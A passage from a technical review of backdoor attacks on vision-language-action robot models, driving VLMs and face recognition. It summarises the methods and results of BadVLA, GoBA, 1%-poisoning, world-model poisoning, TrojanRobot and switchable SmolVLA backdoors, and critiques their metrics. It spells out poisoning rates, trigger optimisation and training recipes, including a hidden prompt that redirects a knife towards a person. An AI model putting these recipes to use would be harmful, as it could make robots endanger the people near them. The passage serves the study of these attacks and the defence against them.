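Here $x_i$ is a clean input and $T(x_i,\delta)$ is the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added. The first term keeps the features of clean scenes close to what they were. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the features of triggered scenes move away from those of clean ones. The factor $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine similarity between the features of a scene with and without the trigger, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it.

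In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone. The rest learns to act well on the features of ordinary scenes but is never trained on those of scenes containing the trigger. When the trigger appears after deployment, it receives unfamiliar features, and the arm tends to start normally and then drift off course.

Both stages are necessary. Without the second stage, the arm completed no tasks, whether or not the trigger was present. Without the term that pushes the features apart, the trigger had almost no effect.

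This procedure doesn't specify a particular wrong movement, so the attack is untargeted. The conclusion of *BadVLA* correctly calls it untargeted and leaves targeted attacks to later work, although the introduction lists "Targeted attack design" among the paper's contributions.

### The normalised attack success rate

*BadVLA* corrects its ASR for ordinary failures, including any that the trigger object causes by getting in the way of an untampered robot. The formula uses four success rates:

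$$\text{ASR} = \min\!\left(1,\;\left(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)\times 100\%$$

$SR_w$ and $SR_{w/o}$ are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger. The same symbols with hats are the model's rates before tampering. The first factor is the relative drop in success rate when the trigger is present. The second is meant to lower the score if the backdoor harms performance without the trigger.

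One test used a red mug as the trigger and tasks from LIBERO-Object. The original model completed 95% of tasks with the mug in view and 98.3% without it. The backdoored model completed 5% with the mug and 100% without it. The first factor is $1 - 5/95 = 0.947$, the second is $100/98.3 = 1.017$, and the ASR is 96.4%. The second factor raised the score because the backdoored model did slightly better than the original on clean scenes.

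The formula can also understate how often an attack works. *BadVLA* includes a test of another model, SpatialVLA, on picking up a Coke can in the SimplerEnv simulator. Every triggered attempt failed, but the ASR was only 87.5% because the clean success rate had fallen from 80% to 70%. All the success rates in that test are multiples of 10%, so there may have been only ten attempts per condition, in which case one fewer clean success would account for the entire reduction in ASR.

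On LIBERO, with variants of OpenVLA, the average ASR was 98.3% for a block of pixels, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for a red stick. The clean success rate stayed at 93% or above. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but the success rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 episodes per suite. Two simpler poisoning methods, tested for comparison, left the arm unable to complete any task. Simple poisoning can still work on VLA models, as the next attack shows.

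### GoBA: a chosen goal from poisoned demonstrations

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset of demonstrations for others to train on, but never touches the model. In the poisoned demonstrations, the instruction is unchanged, but a box with a toxic warning label stands on the table, and the arm picks it up and places it on the right-hand side. These demonstrations, which human operators recorded by steering the simulated arm, made up 10% of the training data.

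The researchers trained two models, π0 and OpenVLA, and evaluated them on all four LIBERO suites, repeating each evaluation three times. They sorted the triggered episodes into three levels by how far the arm got with the attacker's task. At the first level, the arm touches nothing. At the second, it tries to grasp and place the box but fails, and at the third it succeeds.

With π0, the arm put the box where the attacker wanted it in an average of 97.0% of triggered episodes. With OpenVLA it succeeded in 58.4%, and in most of the others it went for the box but did not finish the task. OpenVLA's general weakness at manipulation explains only part of this gap, since on LIBERO-Object the backdoored model completed 92.9% of the user's tasks without the trigger but only 63.1% of the attacker's with it. The box may have been hard to hold, as Zhou, Xiao and colleagues also found that triggers that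 are difficult to grasp turn successes into failed attempts. The trigger's colour mattered a good deal, but its size made almost no difference.

Clean success rates fell by at most 0.3 points, and in most settings the backdoored model did slightly better than the published baseline.

For comparison with BadVLA, the researchers also scored the OpenVLA runs with the normalised ASR, which averaged 99.6%. The same model therefore has an ASR of 99.6% if one measures failure of the user's task, or 58.4% if one measures success of the attacker's. On LIBERO-Long the normalised figure was 100%, although the user's task was still completed in about 1% of triggered episodes. The clean success rate had risen by five points, which pushed the product in the formula above 1, and the formula caps it at 1.

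The comparison also contains a small error. The row for BadVLA's pixel trigger repeats the results for its red stick, so it gives an average of 96.2% instead of 98.3%. With the correct average, GoBA still leads on this measure, but by less.

### Hijacking with 1% poisoned data

A careful curator might notice if one in ten demonstrations in a dataset showed the wrong task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of poisoned demonstrations to 1%. On LIBERO-Spatial, this meant five of 500 demonstrations, from only five of the ten tasks. The attacker again aimed to make the robot perform a complete task, such as picking up a cup and setting it on a plate.

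With so few poisoned examples, a model normally learns the attacker's task badly. To make the trigger easier to learn, Huang and colleagues first adjusted the surface pattern, size and position of a simulated object until a frozen copy of the model attended to it and the model's outputs shifted towards the attacker's movements. They then trained the model with two adapters, one on the clean demonstrations and the other on the poisoned ones, so that the many clean examples did not outweigh the few poisoned ones. Finally, they merged both adapters into the model's weights.

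Each model ran 500 episodes per suite without the trigger and 500 with it. GoBA was also tested with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Model | Clean success, no backdoor | Clean success, Huang and colleagues' backdoor | Attacker's task completed, Huang and colleagues | Attacker's task completed, GoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 7.7% |
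| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 13.9% |

GoBA's attack success rate on π0 fell from 97.0% to 13.3% when the attacker had a tenth of the data, although the target task was also different. The arm still moved towards the trigger object almost every time but failed later. On one suite, nearly half of GoBA's episodes with OpenVLA-OFT failed between lifting the object and releasing it.

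The comparison favours Huang and colleagues' new attack in two ways. Their attacker controls the training and can inspect the model's internals, while a GoBA attacker only needs to add data to the training set. With OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned the clean tasks, whereas the competing attacks started from general base weights. This may explain some of the difference in clean success.

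Most of the gain seems to come from optimising the trigger object. After the same two-adapter training on LIBERO-Spatial, the attacker's task succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with the unoptimised object and 86.4% with the optimised one. With the optimised object and a single shared adapter, it still succeeded in 68.8%. An attacker who could only supply data might therefore do much better than GoBA, provided they had a copy of the victim's model to design the trigger with.

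Huang and colleagues also retested BadVLA. With the trigger present, the user's task failed in 91.2% of episodes on OpenVLA and 66.7% on π0.5. These rates include tasks the arm would have failed anyway. With the trigger object on the table, untampered OpenVLA failed 32.3% of the time and untampered π0.5 failed 5.9%, so part of the attack's apparent advantage on OpenVLA comes from OpenVLA being the weaker model.

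This is the only simulator study of VLA models discussed here that also included a physical arm. The researchers trained π0.5 on four tasks for a small six-jointed AgileX PiPER, with 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones per task. When a blue cup was on the table, the arm was supposed to ignore the instruction and put the cup on a white plate. It did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), and the rate for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 70%.

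The user's task failed in 72 of the 80 trials with the trigger, a cup, but this is weaker evidence of the attack's effect because the same policy failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup. On the hardest task, which has two steps, the arm achieved the attacker's goal in 70% of trials with the trigger and completed the user's task in 30% of trials without it. The attacker can choose an easy goal, so the attack's success rate can exceed the robot's usual rate.

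### Poisoning through a world model

Demonstrations are expensive, so some developers now generate extra ones with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and can produce a video of a robot doing a task. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, asked whether an attacker could poison this step. In their scenario, the attacker sells recordings of a robot behaving safely. The attacker alters the video frames so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but so that a world model starting from them generates a dangerous demonstration. A customer who inspected the recordings would find nothing wrong with the robot's behaviour.

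The researchers attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model that generates video from text, after fine-tuning it on LIBERO. They tested nine dangerous objects in three kinds of scene, such as a bomb near a gift box or a fork near a microwave. For each object and setting, they generated 20 videos and judged by eye whether the arm performed the dangerous action.

When the customer's prompt was vague and the camera position slightly unfamiliar to the world model, the attack worked in 5% of videos with a bottle of oil and 100% of videos with a gun. The average over the nine objects was about 42%. With a specific prompt and a familiar camera position, the average fell to about 4%. The attacker has some influence over the success rate because he chooses the camera position when he records the data, but he doesn't write the prompt.

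These success rates are for videos, and no robot learned from the videos. Rathbun and colleagues found them too unreliable for training a VLA model, with impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere. The software that works out the arm's movements from the video also didn't work well enough on new scenes.

The researchers produced one complete backdoor, in a much simpler setting. An agent learned by trial and error inside a different world model to get past a wall and reach a goal. They altered 5% of its starting scenes. Across five training runs, the agents solved the task as well as untampered ones when the trigger was absent, and headed for the bottom right corner when it was present. This shows that a backdoor attack through a world model can work, but the experiment did not test a robot arm, simulated or real.

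### Why researchers stayed in simulators

The reasons these papers give for using simulators mostly concern data. Jiao and colleagues write that making complex driving scenarios by hand takes a lot of resources and is hard to scale, and that software for describing scenarios gives precise control over what happens in them. Rathbun and colleagues cite the cost of collecting robot demonstrations, which is also why world models attract developers.

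For safety, Liu and colleagues ran their vehicle tests in a closed zone with no other traffic and used cardboard boxes that could not damage the vehicle. Simulators avoid the need for similar precautions when testing a robot arm that has learned to mishandle a knife.

Other likely reasons, inferred from how the experiments work, are practical. The most important is probably the number of trials. Huang and colleagues ran 16,000 simulated episodes for the main results on their own attack. If each trial on a real arm took two minutes, including the time to put the objects back, that many would take more than 500 hours. With the PiPER arm, they ran 160 trials of the backdoored policy and 80 of a clean one.

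A simulator can also restore a scene exactly. In the LIBERO experiments, each triggered episode had a clean counterpart with the same starting positions, so the trigger was nearly the only difference between them. On a real table, someone has to put the cup back by hand, and small differences in its position may affect whether the grasp works.

Scoring is automatic too, since the simulator tracks every object's position. In the 1% study, a cup counted as placed on the plate only if it was within 5.2 centimetres of the centre, touching neither the table nor the gripper, and almost motionless for 12 steps in a row. A human observer could not apply that rule consistently. Huang and colleagues also used recorded object positions in their attack, to draw each new version of the trigger into the scene correctly.

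Finally, a simulated trigger can look the same every time. BadVLA's block of pixels is added directly to the camera image, so lighting and viewing angle cannot affect it. To use it on a real robot, an attacker would need access to the camera feed or would have to print the pattern, which might not work. The papers call their mugs and boxes "physical" triggers to distinguish them from such patches, but in the LIBERO runs these objects are also simulated. *BEAT*, which uses objects as triggers for household agents controlled by VLMs, notes that their appearance varies widely with viewpoint and lighting, which makes them difficult to implant reliably.

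## Tests on photographs and recorded robot data

Several research groups have tested backdoored models on real photographs or on recordings from real robots, without running a robot. Such a test can show whether a model responds to the trigger, but not whether an arm would complete the attacker's task.

### Objects worn on the face

The first large test with real trigger objects was in face recognition. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors. In 2,670 of the 3,205 images, the volunteer wore one of seven triggers. The researchers labelled some of the triggered images as a different, chosen person and added them to the training data until they made up a quarter of it. The table lists the ASR for three standard networks, measured as the share of the remaining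 triggered images that the model identified as the chosen person.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

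The earrings were the only trigger that failed. Their attack success rate on DenseNet was 85%, but that model's accuracy on people without a trigger had fallen from 100% to 63%, which anyone using it would have noticed.

The earrings failed because of their position, not their size, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. A face recognition model relies mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at the edge. When Wenger and colleagues edited the images to move the earrings onto the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their ASR from 99% to 81%, and the bandana's fell from 98% to 72%. Position probably matters less for a robot's object finder, which has to search the whole table, but a trigger could still fail if it lies in a part of the image that has little effect on the trained model's output.

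The two largest triggers, sunglasses and bandanas, often still worked when blur, compression or noise noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With some of the smaller triggers, the ASR fell along with the accuracy.

An attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. Models trained on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in responded about as well to people wearing real ones.

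These high rates were measured under familiar conditions, with the same ten people, the same objects and the same phone used for both the training and test images. It can be hard to work out afterwards which object triggers a backdoor. The method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) included the right object in its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

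### Balloons, cones and footballs in the road

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) later tested physical triggers on VLMs that advise a self-driving car. When asked for the safe action in a street scene, their model was trained to recommend sudden braking or acceleration whenever a particular object was in view. They made the triggered training images by using an image editor to add the object to 3,000 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

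They trained the model on each edited image together with the original. Without the originals, the model recommended the attacker's action on nearly all images containing the trigger, but also on at least 96% of clean images.

On edited test images, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended the attacker's action in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the object and the action. The researchers then tested it on real photographs that they took themselves or found online: 100 of people holding a red balloon, 25 of traffic cones and 25 of footballs. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of the balloon photographs, and the attack's success rate for the other combinations of object and action ranged from 65% to 92%.

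Real photographs were therefore no harder than edited ones, although the comparison is rough. With 25 photographs, a 70% success rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The editor may also have drawn some objects badly, and people who photograph a balloon tend to make it easy to see. The model did worse in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. None of these tests used the model's advice to control a car.

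Two later attacks on driving VLMs used less realistic triggers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, digitally blended faint reflections of objects such as cars and birds into the front camera's image. The backdoored model was meant to start its answer with a long irrelevant passage, delaying its advice to the car. It did so in 0% to 46% of triggered cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage.

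*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti with a question translated from English into Chinese. The combination worked every time when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Averaged over three poisoning levels, the translated question alone succeeded in 85% of cases on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, while the graffiti alone succeeded in only 30% and 12%. An image generator added the graffiti to the pictures, so the study did not test paint on a real wall. Before averaging, all the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 triggered test cases per setting.

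Of these three attacks, only the one with balloons, cones and footballs has been tested on photographs of real trigger objects.

### TrojanRobot's module on new images and new text

In the late-2024 version of the TrojanRobot paper, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned moondream2 to serve as a poisoned perception module, using 270 phone photographs, half of them with the trigger in view. They tested it on 50 image-text pairs. The model gave the intended text for all of the triggered pairs and 96% of the clean ones.

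In the later version, Wang and colleagues used the same base model and number of training photographs, but the module gave the intended list of object names for only 38% of triggered photographs. These were new photographs, taken with the same model of phone as the training set and paired with new lists.

To find out what the module had trouble with, they tested it in four settings:

1. lists and images from the training set
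2. lists from the training set with new images
3. new lists with images from the training set
4. new lists with new images

The second setting isolates the effect of unfamiliar images, and the third isolates the effect of unfamiliar text. Average accuracy over clean and triggered cases declined from the first setting to the fourth. It was lower in the third setting than in the second, so new lists of text reduced accuracy more than new images did.

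This is surprising because the attack is supposed to depend on seeing a CD. A likely explanation is that the module has to both recognise the CD and rotate the list correctly. The fine-tuning data paired each list with many photographs, so the model could have memorised particular answers without learning the general rule. We can't tell from the accuracy score whether missed CDs or incorrectly rearranged lists were more common, because both count as the same error.

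Familiar text may also explain the perfect score in 2024. The robot in that version had only four instructions, and the test set probably resembled the training data more closely.

### Other cameras and steeper angles

Wang and colleagues used the cameras on two robot arms to repeat the hardest setting with new lists and images. They also photographed scenes from different angles, where 0° means the camera faces the surface squarely. The table gives module test accuracy, which is how often the module alone returned the intended list.

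| Test images | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15, as in training | 38% | 98% |
| Camera on the UR3e arm | 32% | 100% |
| Camera on the smaller myCobot arm | 22% | 95% |
| Angle of 0–15° | 42% | 100% |
| Angle of 15–30° | 43% | 100% |
| Angle of 30–45° | 30% | 100% |
| Angle of 45–60° | 25% | 100% |
| Angle of 60–75° | 0% | 100% |

The differences between cameras are small. The three averages and their spreads are consistent with about 20 triggered images per run, so the gap between the phone and the UR3e's camera is little more than one image. The myCobot's camera may really be worse, but the gap is only about three images. Most of the drop from the 2024 score was already present with the phone, so a change of camera cannot be the main cause.

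The effect of angle is much clearer, as the module no longer recognised the CD at 60° or 75°. A flat disc seen at an angle $\theta$ from the perpendicular looks like an ellipse whose height is $\cos\theta$ times its width, so the CD looks half as tall as it is wide at 60° and only about a quarter as tall at 75°. An attacker could avoid this problem if the robot's camera looks down from above, as the UR3e's did in the photograph tests, but not if it views the table from a low position at the side.

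Other backdoors have the same weakness. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes tests that used two phones to photograph printed trigger stickers. Two older attacks became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off-centre.

Broader training data may help a trigger work from more angles. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an object-detector backdoor triggered by a mug. The attacker photographs the mug from all sides and trains the detector on these views at different sizes, so that it learns to recognise the object rather than one picture of it. A mug also keeps more of its shape than a CD when the camera moves to the side. TrojanRobot's 0% at steep angles is therefore probably a limit of its module and trigger, and a better-prepared attacker might do well there.

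### Why the clean score stays high

The module's clean score barely changes with the camera or the angle. Wang and colleagues explain that clean images contain no trigger, so distortion of the other objects does not affect its recognition. On a clean image, the module has to copy the list it received, which it can do without using the image.

A module that always copied its list would score 100% on clean images and 0% on triggered ones, which is the result at 60° to 75°. A high clean score shows that the module seldom raises a false alarm or garbles a list, but not whether it can recognise the trigger.

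The average of the two scores is misleading for the same reason. The paper gives averages of 68% for the phone, 66% for the UR3e's camera and 58% for the myCobot's, but a module that never reacted to anything would average 50%.

The clean score did fall in a more realistic test on photographs the UR3e's camera took of the eighteen task scenes from above. The fine-tuned module returned the right list for 85% of the clean scenes and 31% of the triggered ones. If the paper scored the four single-object instructions as failures, as it did for GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in about 40% of the scenes where it was possible.

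GPT-4o, the general VLM in the prime scheme, made no errors on the clean scenes, and its scores of 78% to 100% on the triggered ones were the highest possible for each attack. These scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked each attack's trigger object for having the best average across several VLMs in tests of this kind. Even so, they are far above the average ASRs of 35% to 56% on the arm. Most of the prime scheme's failures on hardware therefore probably came from other parts of the robot, whereas the fine-tuned module was already failing on still images.

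### A backdoor that can be switched off

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tested VLA models on recorded data. Their main model was SmolVLA, which is small, with about 450 million weights. They used two public sets of recordings in which the SO-100, a six-jointed arm, sorts cubes into boxes or puts a toy brick in a container. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations.

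The attacks combine up to three triggers: a particular starting pose of the arm, a faint pattern over the camera image, and a marker added to the instruction. The first attack requires the pose and the pattern, the second requires the pose and the marker, and the third requires all three. In the second and third attacks, a different marker suppresses the backdoor even if the other triggers are present. The model learns this from poisoned data that pairs the same pose, and in the third attack the same pattern, with the attacker's movement under one marker and the correct movement under the other.

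The two attacks that could be switched off succeeded in 63% to 71% of triggered cases, and never when the suppressing marker was present. The third attack never activated when one or two of its three triggers were missing, so a tester who found only two of them would still see normal behaviour. The first attack, which was less selective, succeeded in 79% of cases on cube sorting and 43% on the brick task, where the paper also reports a 46% rate of unintended activation.

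The markers work more like passwords than meaningful words. Ordinary phrases such as "attack now" never activated the second attack, but some unfamiliar markers in the same format did, in up to 48% of cases. A harmless tag in an instruction could therefore activate the attack by accident, provided the arm was in the trigger pose.

### How the SmolVLA study scored success

These success rates are based on predicted actions, not completed movements. SmolVLA predicts 50 steps of motion at a time. For the main ASR, Syeda and Elmahallawy checked only the first predicted step at each of 100 recorded moments not used in training. They counted the attack as successful if that step was within 1.5 standard deviations of the attacker's chosen action.

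The ASR depends on this cut-off. For the second attack on cube sorting, it was 44% at 1.0 standard deviations, 67% at 1.5 and 83% at 2.0. The suppression worked at every cut-off tested, as the suppressed model never matched the attacker's action.

In the second attack on cube sorting, an average of 67% of the 50 steps matched the attacker's action, so the effect lasted beyond the first step. But all 50 steps come from a single prediction. On a running robot, the model would receive new images and joint positions, and it might correct the movement or make it worse. A recording cannot show which, because the next recorded image is the same whatever the model predicts.

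The paper also uses "clean accuracy" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of clean moments at which the prediction does not match the attacker's action. A policy that failed every task in some other way could therefore still score 100%. The paper separately reports that the poisoned policies completed 83% to 91% of clean recorded episodes. No arm was running, so that figure must also be an estimate based on predictions.

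In the poisoned episodes, the starting-pose trigger replaced the model's joint reading with the altered starting pose at every step, wherever the arm really was. A real arm leaves its starting pose as soon as it moves, so an attacker would have to keep feeding the model false joint readings or rely on the trigger working in the first moments. The image pattern was also added digitally to each frame, so neither trigger was an object in front of the camera.

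Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the attacks with the larger OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks, where the attack success rate was only 24% to 55%. OpenVLA does not take joint readings as a separate input, so they wrote the pose into the instruction as text. The model, the tasks and one of the triggers all differed from those in the tests on recordings, so the lower rates do not show that the simulator was a harder test.

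The paper includes a physical arm, but the poisoned model never controlled it. The researchers scripted a DOFBOT Pro, a small desktop arm, to drift sideways and miss its grasp under one marker and to sort rubbish normally under the other. They chose the trigger by hand and describe the result as a demonstration of the intended behaviour. They left testing the poisoned model on the arm for later because SmolVLA was pretrained on a different arm, and they would first have to check that it could control this one reliably without an attack.

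## Trials on physical arms with modular policies

Wang and colleagues have run their poisoned perception module on two physical arms. The first trial, published in November 2024, used a small desktop arm and four instructions. The second, published in January 2025, was a larger trial on the UR3e. The fine-tuned version of the module had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 75% in the first trial and 17% in the second. In both trials, an attack succeeded if the arm performed the action the attacker had specified.

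### Four instructions on a desktop arm

The November trial used a myCobot 280-Pi, a six-jointed arm made by Elephant Robotics. A language model called Yi-large planned the arm's movements, and a VLM from the same family found the objects. Wang and colleagues put their fine-tuned module in front of the VLM. The module was meant to swap the two object names when a CD was in view. The arm attempted each instruction five times with the CD and five times without it.

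| Instruction | Clean success | ASR | What the swap asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the triangle board to the human | 80% | 60% | Move the human to the triangle board |
| Move the rubbish to the bin | 100% | 100% | Move the bin to the rubbish |
| Move the red chess to the black chess | 100% | 100% | Move the black piece to the red one |
| Pick the nearly falling wallet on the desktop | 80% | 40% | Pick up the desktop |
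| Average | 90% | 75% | |

The same module had given the intended text for every triggered still image. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why the arm did worse. Its camera differed from the phone used for the training photographs in lighting, angle and resolution, and the planner, the finder and the camera calibration all introduced errors. The trial can't separate these causes. In the team's later tests, the fine-tuned module recognised fewer triggered scenes through the myCobot's camera than through the phone's, which gives some support to the first reason. Ordinary errors had caused the arm to fail only two of its twenty clean trials.

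All five failed attacks involved the triangle board or the wallet. The arm also failed once on each of these without the CD, so these instructions may simply have been harder. They are also the only two that the swap makes impossible, since the myCobot cannot carry a person or pick up the desktop. Half of those ten attempts still counted as successes, so the scorers must have accepted movements aimed at the right things, such as reaching for the person and then going to the board.

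In the January version, Wang and colleagues print the four object lists they used for fine-tuning, which match the four myCobot instructions exactly. The November module probably learned from the same lists, since it had the same number of training photographs. If so, the 75% measures how well the backdoor worked on commands it had been trained on.

### Eighteen instructions on the UR3e

On the UR3e, Wang and colleagues ran eighteen instructions three times each with each of four object finders. Each attack therefore had 54 triggered trials per finder, for a total of 864 across the four attacks. The fine-tuned module again swapped names when a CD was in view. The other three attacks used GPT-4o with a hidden prompt.

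| Finder | Clean, no backdoor | Clean, fine-tuned module | Clean, permutation | ASR, fine-tuned module | ASR, permutation | ASR, stagnation | ASR, intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-vl-max | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-vl-max-latest | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
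| Average | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The table leaves out clean success under the stagnation and intentional attacks because the paper gives exactly the same figures for them as for the robot with no backdoor, including the spread between runs for all four finders. Fresh trials on a physical arm would be unlikely to match that closely, so Wang and colleagues may have reused the no-backdoor figures because GPT-4o never altered a clean list in the photograph tests. That would be risky, since GPT-4o made no errors on clean photographs in the permutation attack either, yet clean success on the arm fell from 16 tasks to 13 with Qwen-vl-max.

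The fine-tuned module's low ASR is consistent with it working mostly on the lists it was trained on. Four of the eighteen instructions use those lists, and they account for 12 of every 54 trials, or 22%. The module's ASR ranged from 9% to 24% across the four finders, so nearly all of its successes could have come from those four instructions, although at least one of the 13 successes with Qwen-vl-max-latest must have come from another. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues do not break the UR3e results down by instruction. The arm, the planner and the finders had also changed since the November trial, and any of these changes could have contributed to the fall in ASR from 75%.

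The zero in the table, where MiniGPT-v2 failed all 54 trials of the intentional attack, needs a different explanation. In this attack, the module replaced the last name in the list with "wearing white person", so that the arm would take whatever it was holding to a particular user. "Move the knife to the bin" would then send the knife to that person. The two Qwen models usually found the target, but MiniGPT-v2 probably could not use such an odd phrase to locate the person. Every trial depended on finding the same person, so this one weakness could account for all the failures.

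An attacker who checked the wording beforehand might have done much better. The stagnation attack had an ASR of 43% on MiniGPT-v2, so the zero doesn't mean that a robot using that model is safe. The zero also distorts the averages. Without MiniGPT-v2, the intentional attack averages 59% and the stagnation attack 60%, so stagnation's apparent lead depends on that one finder.

### Where the attacks were lost

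The robot with Qwen-vl-max, which was the most reliable before the tampering, is the best one for tracing the failures. The table below gives its rates as trials out of 54. The third row comes from the module's test on photographs from the UR3e's camera.

| Stage | Fine-tuned module | Permutation | Stagnation | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered trials | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Trials where the attack is possible | 42 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
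| Intended list returned, judging by photographs | 17 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| Attack carried out by the arm | 10 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| Share surviving after the module | 59% | 64% | 93% | 83% |

The permutation attack can make at most 14 swaps per run, an ASR of 0.78, because four of the instructions involve only one object. GPT-4o reached that limit on the photographs, but the arm carried out only nine swaps per run, an ASR of 0.50. If GPT-4o did as well on the running robot as on the photographs, the other five swaps per run were lost in later steps.

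With the fine-tuned module, most of the failed attacks failed before the finder received anything. The module returned the intended list for only 17 of the 42 photographs where a swap was possible, so 25 attacks failed at this stage. Another seven failed later. Replacing the small model with GPT-4o eliminated the early failures but not the later kind.

The robot's ordinary unreliability explains only part of the failures after the module. Without a backdoor, the robot completed 89% of its tasks. At that rate, it would have carried out about 12 of the 14 swaps per run instead of nine. Once past the module, the stagnation and intentional attacks succeeded 93% and 83% of the time, close to the ordinary rate, but the two attacks that swap names succeeded only 59% and 64% of the time. Since the arm, the finder and the model that rewrites the text were the same throughout, the swap itself is the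 most likely cause of the extra failures.

Another possible cause is that the arm confused the permutation attack's trigger, a blue block, with a block named in the instruction. Four of the 14 instructions name a block. But the fine-tuned module lost a similar share of its swaps with a CD as its trigger, and the intentional attack, which also used a CD, lost far fewer. Confusion over the block was probably one cause of the failures, but not the main one.

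The photographs and the arm trials were separate tests, so this comparison doesn't follow any single attack from the module to the gripper. The 59% figure is also based on only 17 correct lists, which may have been mostly the familiar ones.

### Swaps that no arm could complete

A swapped instruction is often harder than the original because people tend to ask robots to move small things to large ones. After the swap, the large thing has to move. Of the 14 instructions that the permutation attack can affect, six become physically impossible:

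- "Push the red block to the table", "Move the lid to the table" and the two-part instruction about the weighing scales all require the arm to move a table.
- The instruction about the falling wallet requires it to pick up the desktop.
- "Move the triangle board to the human" and "Give the knife to the human" require it to move a person.

The other eight instructions are possible in principle, though not all are easy. Swapping a red and a black chess piece makes almost no difference to the arm. Three require the arm to pick up a bin, which may be too wide for the gripper, and another requires it to lift a flat plate and put it on a piece of fruit.

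If the arm had to finish the swapped task, the ASR could therefore be at most 8/18, or 0.44. With Qwen-vl-max it was 0.50 in all three runs, so at least one impossible swap must have counted as a success in each run. As in the myCobot trial, the scorers seem to have accepted a suitable attempt in at least some cases.

An ASR that counts attempts is a reasonable measure of danger when the object is a person, because a gripper closing on someone's hand does harm even if it doesn't move the person. It is less useful when the object is the table, because the attacker achieves little beyond stopping the task, yet the average gives both outcomes the same weight.

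Because the paper counts attempts, impossibility alone also cannot explain the missing swaps. These targets may be hard to aim at. A table fills much of the image and has no obvious point to grasp, so the finder may return a position in the middle of another object. A person may be standing beyond the arm's reach, so the control software may refuse to move. The simplest check would be to give the untampered robot the swapped instructions openly and count how many it attempts, but the paper reports no such test.

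### When nothing moves

A successful stagnation attack and a missed grasp both leave the object where it was, so a scorer could mistake an ordinary failure for a successful attack.

With MiniGPT-v2 as its finder, the robot completed only 31% of its ordinary tasks, yet the stagnation attack had an ASR of 43%, or 55% on the 14 instructions it can affect. It seems odd for the attack to succeed more often than the robot completes ordinary tasks. One explanation is that the scorers counted some ordinary failures as successful attacks.

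There is also an innocent explanation. An ordinary two-object task requires the robot to find two things, and stagnation requires it to find only one. Suppose that the robot deals correctly with any single object with probability $p$, and that its failures on different objects are independent. Treating all 14 multi-object instructions as two-object tasks, the expected rates are

$$\text{clean success} = \frac{14p^2 + 4p}{18}, \qquad \text{stagnation ASR} = \frac{14p}{18}$$

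A clean success rate of 0.31 gives a $p$ of about 0.51, and the second formula then predicts an ASR of 0.40. The measured rate was 0.43, a difference of about two trials in 54. The same calculation for the other finders gives the following:

| Finder | Predicted stagnation ASR | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-vl-max | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-vl-max-latest | 0.68 | 0.74 |
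| Average | 0.56 | 0.56 |

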